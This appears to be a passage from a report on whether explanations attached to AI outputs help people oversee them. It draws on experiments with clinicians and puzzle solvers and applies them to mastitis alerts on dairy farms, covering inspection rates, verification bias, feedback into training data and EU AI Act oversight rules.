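| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that explanations can help people judge outputs. People who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so they can't simply have been agreeing with the AI more often. They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. But each group had only 20 people, nobody recorded a first answer, and the paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so at least one set may be a copying error. Even the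 best group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

On the picture puzzles, the language model's explanations seemed to do the opposite. People who read them agreed with 84.2% of right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. These differences were just short of statistically significant, and the two groups' advice came from different models.

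Trust ratings don't reliably track whether explanations improve experts' decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explained advice in its title, yet clinicians gave a system that displayed each symptom's contribution a lower trust rating than a traditional symptom score (4.62 against 4.95). In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' trust was only weakly correlated with how much the AI's reasons overlapped with their own (0.087). Showing farmers the reasons they would have given themselves may therefore increase their trust very little.

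### Whether the explanation lets people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, which might explain these mixed results. They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science, which let people quickly check solutions to problems that take a very long time to solve. For example, it is hard to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but easy to check a finished colouring. Such an explanation lets people keep the AI's right answers and work out the rest themselves, so they can benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

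Verification can work in only one direction. If an AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Fok and Weld also treat verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation.

They conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions, though it may matter for finding faults in a model or predicting how well it will do on new cases. By this argument, a reason that failed the removal test could still help a farmer if it pointed to the right quarter of the udder. That seems correct for a single alert, but over a season a farmer given unfaithful reasons would learn little about when the system goes wrong.

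The X-ray experiments mostly fit the theory. A heatmap or a true remark about a shadow on the lung doesn't establish the diagnosis, and neither reliably improved decisions. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an observation study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, gives a more detailed example. One kind of explanation let radiologists catch errors by looking at individual lesions, but not check how the software had combined the lesions into a stage.

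Cohen and colleagues' logic problems are a harder test of the theory. A reader can follow a written argument step by step and find where it fails, but it is harder to compare a paragraph about shapes with a picture. That would explain why the language model's explanations worked for logic and not for puzzles. But in their list of earlier experiments, Fok and Weld had classed written reasons for logic problems, from a study by Bansal and colleagues, as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues also took their expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues, and these helped much less than the language model's. If one written argument allows verification and another about the same kind of problem doesn't, the theory has to include a way to tell them apart before the results are known.

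### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the theory that over-reliance is a choice. According to that theory, people check an output when

chance that the output is wrong × loss from following a wrong output > cost of checking

In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants solve mazes. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. This goes against the idea that people defer to machines out of fixed habit.

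The arguments about effort and verifiability are compatible, because an explanation may make a check possible that nobody thinks is worth making. The hospital schedulers had the shift plan on the same screen as the advice, so they could check it at a glance, but they looked at it for a smaller share of the time when they had explanations. They were also planning for a ward with invented nurses, where a bad shift would hurt nobody, so even a glance may not have seemed worth the effort.

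The veterinary radiologists' behaviour fits the argument about the effort of checking in one respect. Those who saw the AI's findings first accepted 67% of flags for conditions that needed urgent care, against 65% for those who answered first. For less urgent conditions, the gap was wider, at 76% against 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the diagnoses that mattered most. The argument is less able to explain why the eight who answered first almost never changed their minds, since they could have looked at the X-ray again within seconds. Reconsidering a finished judgement may take mental effort of its own, but the argument becomes hard to refute if such effort can be added after the results are known.

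Both theories are mainly about over-reliance, but in Berger and colleagues' data, rejecting right advice caused a larger loss than accepting wrong advice. Rejected livestock alerts are the same kind of problem. An easy check should help with this too, since it can confirm an output as well as refute it, but the maze studies don't establish how large that effect is.

### From the screen to the barn

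A farmer can verify many alerts better than a radiologist can verify a computer's reading of a scan. The radiologist has little besides the scan, while the farmer can go to the cow, squirt milk from the quarter named in the alert and look for clots. This makes clinical mastitis more like a maze than like most tasks in the experiments. As with the maze, though, the check is better at confirming than at ruling out. Clots confirm the disease, but clean milk doesn't rule it out, because some of the cows with smaXtec alerts became visibly ill only days later.

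The main obstacle to checking an alert is the walk to the cow. Suppose it takes five minutes to find and examine a cow, and 19% of alerts are right, as in the DeLaval herds. The farmer then spends about 26 minutes for each sick cow found. An explanation that names the quarter and saves one minute per cow checked would reduce this to 21 minutes. One that let the farmer dismiss half of the false alerts from the office, without losing any true ones, would reduce it to 16. Results from Steeneveld's network suggest that half is too hopeful when the explanation uses only data from the robot, since the network removed about a third of the false alerts and lost a tenth of the true ones. Still, explanations save the most time when they make the trip unnecessary. The experiments with clinicians did not test this, because the participants already had the evidence in front of them.

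False alerts are also far more common on farms than wrong advice was in the experiments. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by ten percentage points for right outputs and by three for wrong ones, a good result by the standards of this research. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right in about 62 of every 100 disagreements, so the explanation would add about six good decisions and one bad one. Among 100 DeLaval alerts that a farmer was inclined to ignore, it would add about two checks of sick cows and between two and three checks of cows without clinical mastitis. That is still a good trade-off if the farmer only walks over and looks, but a poor one if the farmer treats every cow whose alert sounds convincing.

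In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Farmers rarely know how accurate their alerts are, and they may not be able to learn this from experience. If a farmer treats a cow after an alert and the cow stays well, the drug may have worked or the alert may have been false. If the farmer ignores a correct alert and the cow recovers without treatment, nobody finds out that the alert was correct.

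Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, so that nobody has to judge advice. A second person settles any disagreement. This method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, and it beat advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 versions. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

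Having a second person review disagreements with the AI would probably work badly for mastitis alerts if that person only gave another opinion. In the pooled data, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. With four false alerts for every true one, those rates would lead farmers to accept many false alerts. Most of the Bavarian farmers also handled their lists alone. A quick milk test could replace the second person. It would add new evidence, whereas another opinion might repeat the same mistake, but someone would still have to walk to the cow.

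## What explanations add to human oversight on a farm

Cows' health initially deteriorated on farms that switched to milking robots. Bonestroo (2022), in *Sensor-based mastitis management in automatic milking system farms*, suggests this might be because farmers became worse at noticing disease once they no longer milked the cows themselves. On these farms, the classifier checks the milk first, and the farmer has to catch its mistakes. *Human oversight* means an arrangement like this, in which a person can notice and correct a system's errors.

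### How many cases the farmer catches

A farmer finds a sick cow through an alert only if the system flags her and the farmer then inspects her. This gives one formula for the benefit and one for the work:

share of cases caught through alerts = sensitivity × inspection rate for true alerts

inspections = true alerts × inspection rate for true alerts + false alerts × inspection rate for false alerts

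On the seven Dutch farms where Buma's study covered every listed cow, the farmers had inspected the cow after 10 of the 39 alerts for cows with clinical mastitis (26%) and after 5 of the other 382 alerts (1.3%). An alert was therefore about 20 times as likely to lead to an inspection if the cow had clinical mastitis, but the farmers inspected too few cows to find most of the cases.

Buma's counts don't include cows that weren't on the list, so we can't calculate sensitivity from them. The Lely robots in the Bavarian study flagged 61 of 78 clinical cases, or 78%. If the Dutch robots flagged the same share, out of 100 cows with clinical mastitis, about 22 would raise no alert, 58 would raise an alert that nobody had inspected, and the farmer would have found the other 20. This estimate combines two studies several years apart, and the farmers may have found some of the 58 later in the day.

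At these rates, a sensor that flagged every case would raise the share caught from 20% to only 26%, while doubling the inspection rate for true alerts would raise it to 40%. Explanations could therefore help more than better sensors on such farms, if they changed which cows farmers inspected.

Suppose one explanation helps farmers recognise true alerts, so they inspect ten more cows with clinical mastitis but no more cows without it. Suppose another only persuades farmers to inspect more often, raising both inspection rates by 26 percentage points. The table shows the effect of each explanation on the Dutch alerts.

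| | Clinical cases found (of 39) | Other cows inspected (of 382) | Total inspections | Extra inspections per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 10 | 5 | 15 | – |
| Explanation that helps farmers recognise true alerts | 20 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Explanation that is merely persuasive | 20 | 103 | 123 | 11 |
| Inspecting every alert | 39 | 382 | 421 | 14 |

The persuasive explanation also doubles the number of cases found. It adds about three inspections a day on each farm, or 15 minutes if each takes five, which some farmers would accept. But checking the same number of the remaining alerts at random would have found about eight extra cases, so most of the gain comes from inspecting more cows. A rule to check three more alerts a day would do nearly as well without any explanation.

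These results depend on how the persuasion works. If it doubled both rates instead of adding the same number of points to each, farmers would find the same 20 cases with only 30 inspections, because they would still ignore almost all the false alerts. The experiments with doctors and members of the public can't show which effect is more realistic, because wrong outputs were much rarer in them than they are on farms.

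The inspection rate also affects which alert threshold is best. In the DeLaval herds, the stricter threshold flagged 31% of clinical cases and the looser one flagged 61%, but the looser threshold's list was three times as long. A farmer who inspected every cow on the short list would catch 31% of cases. To catch more with the long list, the farmer would have to inspect more than half of its true alerts, about twice the Dutch rate. An explanation that helped farmers pick out the true alerts could make the longer list worth using. Without one, farmers might catch more disease with the shorter list, even though it omits more of the sick cows.

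### Sick cows that raise no alert

Explanations attached to alerts don't help farmers find sick cows that the system didn't flag. In the Bavarian Lely herds, these cows made up 22% of the clinical cases.

Sick cows that the alerts miss are also hard to find by other means. The Lely lists left out 1,739 cows, of which 17 had clinical mastitis, so a farmer who examined unflagged cows at random would find about one case per 100 cows. Among the alerts that Buma's farmers hadn't checked, the rate was one in 14. A farmer with a spare half hour should therefore usually spend it on the alert list, even though the list misses some sick cows.

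The missed cases may differ from the detected ones. SmaXtec's bolus alerts rely heavily on temperature, but usually only severe mastitis causes fever. Eight of the 40 clinical cases that Pries and colleagues recorded were severe, a larger share than in an earlier study. *E. coli* and related bacteria, which tend to cause fever, were also unusually common. In an experiment they cite, a component of *E. coli* gave cows a fever, but one from *Staphylococcus aureus*, another common cause of mastitis, did not. Pries and colleagues therefore suspect that the system detects some infections more readily than others, though they couldn't test this without examining the unflagged cows.

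The number of missed cases could be large. The nine herds each had at least 230 cows in milk and reported an average of 14.7 treated cases of mastitis per 100 cows a year. That works out to at least 300 cases a year, but the study recorded only 40 after alerts between January and November 2025. Some farms may have taken part for only a few months and some alerts may have gone unreported, so the gap is not an estimate of missed cases.

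If the suspicion is right, information about the whole system would be more useful than reasons for individual alerts. A farmer who knows that the alerts respond mainly to fever also knows to keep looking for mastitis in cows without a fever. Eight of the nine German farms milked conventionally, so staff could check for mastitis at milking. A farm with milking robots that relied on the same alerts would need another way to find these cows, such as the milk filter or the monthly cell counts.

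The software may also send no alert about a cow because her sensor has failed. It could report that it has received no data from her since yesterday, so that the farmer doesn't assume she is healthy.

### How the farmer's diligence affects measured accuracy

An accuracy estimate based on farm records depends on how the farm responded to the system's alerts. The table shows the Dutch and German alerts scored in several ways.

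| Alerts | When an alert counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, all 421 | The cow had clinical mastitis, whether or not the farmer had checked her | 9% |
| Dutch, all 421 | The farmer had checked her and found clinical mastitis | 2% |
| Dutch, the 15 checked | The farmer had found clinical mastitis | 67% |
| German, all 102 | The cow had clinical mastitis on the day of sampling | 21% |
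| German, all 102 | She had it that day or within the next four days | 39% |
| German, all 102 | The farm treated her | 77% |

The Dutch figure of 2% comes from counting every unchecked alert as false. The measured positive predictive value is then the real one multiplied by the share of true alerts that the farm inspects, so ignoring alerts lowers it. A farm that cites the low value as its reason for ignoring alerts is making a circular argument.

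Relying on farm records can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system flags 78% of clinical cases, and the farmer finds 26% of the flagged cases but only 5% of the unflagged ones. Out of 100 cases, the records would contain about 20 flagged cases and one unflagged case, giving an apparent sensitivity of 95%. Most of the 22 unflagged cases would be missing because the farmer had little reason to check those cows. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*.

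The German study avoided the simplest form of this bias, which is to count an alert as false merely because nobody looked at the cow. Farm staff sampled the milk after every alert that counted towards the result, and the researchers lost only one of 103 reported alerts, when a shipment went missing. But the 39% figure still depended on the farms in several ways.

Farmers reported the alerts themselves because the researchers couldn't log in to every farm's smaXtec account. The 39% figure is too high if farmers tended to leave out alerts they thought were false. Nobody had to check the cows daily after the first examination, and the farms reported four days later whether mastitis had developed. If they missed mild cases in that time, the figure is too low.

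Treatment may also have made some true alerts look false. If the antibiotics prevented clinical mastitis in all seven cows that received them without showing signs, the share would rise to 46%. If every treated cow would otherwise have fallen ill, it would be 77%, still below the 80% the researchers had expected. That case is unlikely, since most of these cows received only an anti-inflammatory drug.

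The results for individual farms suggest that local differences mattered. All nine alerts were right on one farm, but only one of 17 was right on another. Chance would rarely produce either result if alerts were equally accurate everywhere. The farms may have had different infections or defined abnormal milk differently. They may also have differed in which alerts they reported, since a farm that sent in samples only from cows that looked ill would score close to 100% with almost any system.

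### When farm records train the next classifier

Developers need examples of sick and healthy cows to train a classifier, and farm records are a cheap source. A farmer's rejections can therefore affect future alerts as well as today's. In a proposition published with his thesis, Bonestroo states that a detector built on events that users detected "never performs better than the users themselves".

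A classifier trained on thousands of cows can learn the underlying pattern despite farmers' random mistakes, such as cases they sometimes overlook when tired. But it can't correct mistakes that all the farmers make in the same way.

For example, the Dutch lists included 194 repeated alerts, nine of them for cows with clinical mastitis. If farmers never inspected repeated alerts and the company recorded every uninspected alert as false, the training data would label all 194 as false, including the nine clinical cases. The next classifier would treat cows listed the previous week as safe and stop flagging them. Cows like those nine would then get no alert, so no explanation could draw the farmer's attention to them.

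Something similar could have happened with the Lely robots on the research farm in Steeneveld's study. Staff checked only about 40% of the alerts, and the model learned from their diagnoses. If they skipped a certain kind of alert, the model would have learned to give those alerts a low probability.

Persuasive explanations could distort the records in the opposite direction. A company that counted every treated cow in the German study as a mastitis case would train its next model on 39 cows that never showed the disease. If an explanation makes farmers more willing to treat cows without clear signs, the model will seem more accurate and learn to raise more alerts for such cows.

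An explanation could also improve the records by prompting the farmer to check the cow, as long as the farmer enters the result. The software should record "checked, milk normal" separately from "not checked", and the company should train only on alerts that someone checked. Because farmers choose which cows to check, the company would also need some random checks like those the Portuguese student proposed.

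Another solution is to use measurements instead of farmers' observations. To study how udder inflammation develops, Bonestroo dated its start to the first cell count of at least 200,000 per millilitre. That date doesn't depend on whether the farmer looked at the cow. But a classifier trained on cell counts would also learn to flag subclinical cases, which look like false alerts to a farmer.

### From the alert to the cow's recovery

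Detecting a case is useful only if it leads to action that helps the cow. At a conference in Ghent in June 2026, Roelofs and van Knegsel, of Wageningen University, traced the steps from sensor data to information, the farmer's decision and the outcome for the animal. They argued that researchers know little about the later steps and should now measure how alerts affect animals.

A farmer who inspects a cow only once may miss a case. In the German study, 19 of the 40 clinical cases, including five of the eight severe ones, appeared only after the day of sampling. An explanation could warn the farmer of this delay, but nobody has tested whether farmers who read such a warning check the cow again the next day.

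The next step is choosing a treatment. The farms gave antibiotics to 27 of the 32 cows with mild or moderate mastitis. However, *E. coli* was the most common finding in the affected quarters, and Pries and colleagues cite earlier work in which antibiotics did not help cows clear *E. coli* infections. Some of these cows probably received a drug that did not help them, even though the alert was correct and someone had examined them. A quick test for the type of bacteria might have prevented this, but an explanation of the alert would not have.

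Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the alerts helped the cows. Cows on these farms might have recovered just as well if staff had found the disease at milking a day or two later. In that case, explanations that led to more inspections would have made more work for the farmer without helping the cows.

### Whether European law requires oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as *high-risk*. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and overrule the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify, and most livestock alerts probably qualify under neither.

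One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act is by having a use listed in Annex III. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))* summarises the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Agriculture isn't among them. A livestock system might still fall under employment if the farm also used it to judge its workers, for example by how quickly they responded to alerts.

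The other way is through product safety law. The system must be a regulated product or a *safety component* of one, and the law must require an outside assessment of that product. A safety component is one meant to protect the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them.

The farming examples in the guidelines suggest that this definition probably doesn't include mastitis alerts. Software that chooses where to spray chemicals may be a safety component, because it could spray someone nearby. Software on a drone or robot that forecasts yields or manages irrigation is not, because the Commission doesn't think its failure would endanger people or property. Bad irrigation can ruin a crop, so the Commission doesn't seem to count ordinary farming losses as a danger to property. Mastitis alerts are probably closer to irrigation than to spraying, although the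 guidelines are still a draft and give no livestock example. There is still an argument for including them, because cows are legally property, the guidelines count missed detections as failures, and an untreated cow can die.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the oversight duties even less likely to apply directly to livestock alerts. Systems that serve only convenience, performance or similar non-safety purposes no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Collars and boluses transmit by radio, but a product doesn't qualify if it needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference.

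Milking robots are machinery, which the amendment moved to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add similar requirements to the machinery law, covering AI that affects safety. These requirements could apply to the robot's arm, which might injure a person, but probably not to its list of cows with suspected mastitis.

| Type of system | When the high-risk duties begin |
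|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, through its own law | By 2 August 2028 |

Most of these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. They were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Under the Act, systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

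Farms do have a weaker duty, which applies to every business that uses AI. They must take measures to support the "AI literacy" of their staff, taking into account their experience and how they will use the system. The amended law doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. A dairy farm could sensibly teach its staff how often the alerts are wrong and which cases the system misses. The Bavarian farmers gave their lowest rating to the robot manufacturers' training, so this may be where they need the most help. A fixed rule written by people, such as GEA's, probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, so this duty would not cover it.

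Medicines law has a more direct effect on what happens after an alert. In Germany, farm staff may give antibiotics only if a veterinarian has prescribed them or left valid treatment instructions. National guidelines also restrict treatment during lactation for mastitis that isn't visible. These rules apply whether a classifier or a person raised the suspicion, and they cover the decision that can do the most harm if the alert is false. However, seven of the German cows received antibiotics without signs of clinical mastitis, so farmers still need to use their own judgement.

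### An audit for explanations

Companies can have their AI systems' explanations assessed even where no law requires it. AgrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities, offers an *AI Explainability Audit* for agricultural AI, including livestock systems. The research institute RISE in Sweden and Munster Technological University in Ireland carry out the audits, which usually take two to four weeks. The company supplies documentation, sample explanations and a description of the intended users. The auditors then report on whether the explanations are accurate, consistent and easy to understand, and suggest improvements.

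Such an audit could catch an explanation that farmers would misread, like the heatmap that one agronomist mistook for a temperature map. But it doesn't require access to the system's code or raw data, and without that access auditors would struggle to tell whether an explanation is faithful. The first sheep pain system might well have passed, because it produced fluent sentences about real clinical signs, even though those signs had almost no effect on its predictions. Companies may also choose to give auditors a test version of the system. Auditors could run the removal test if that version let them change the inputs.
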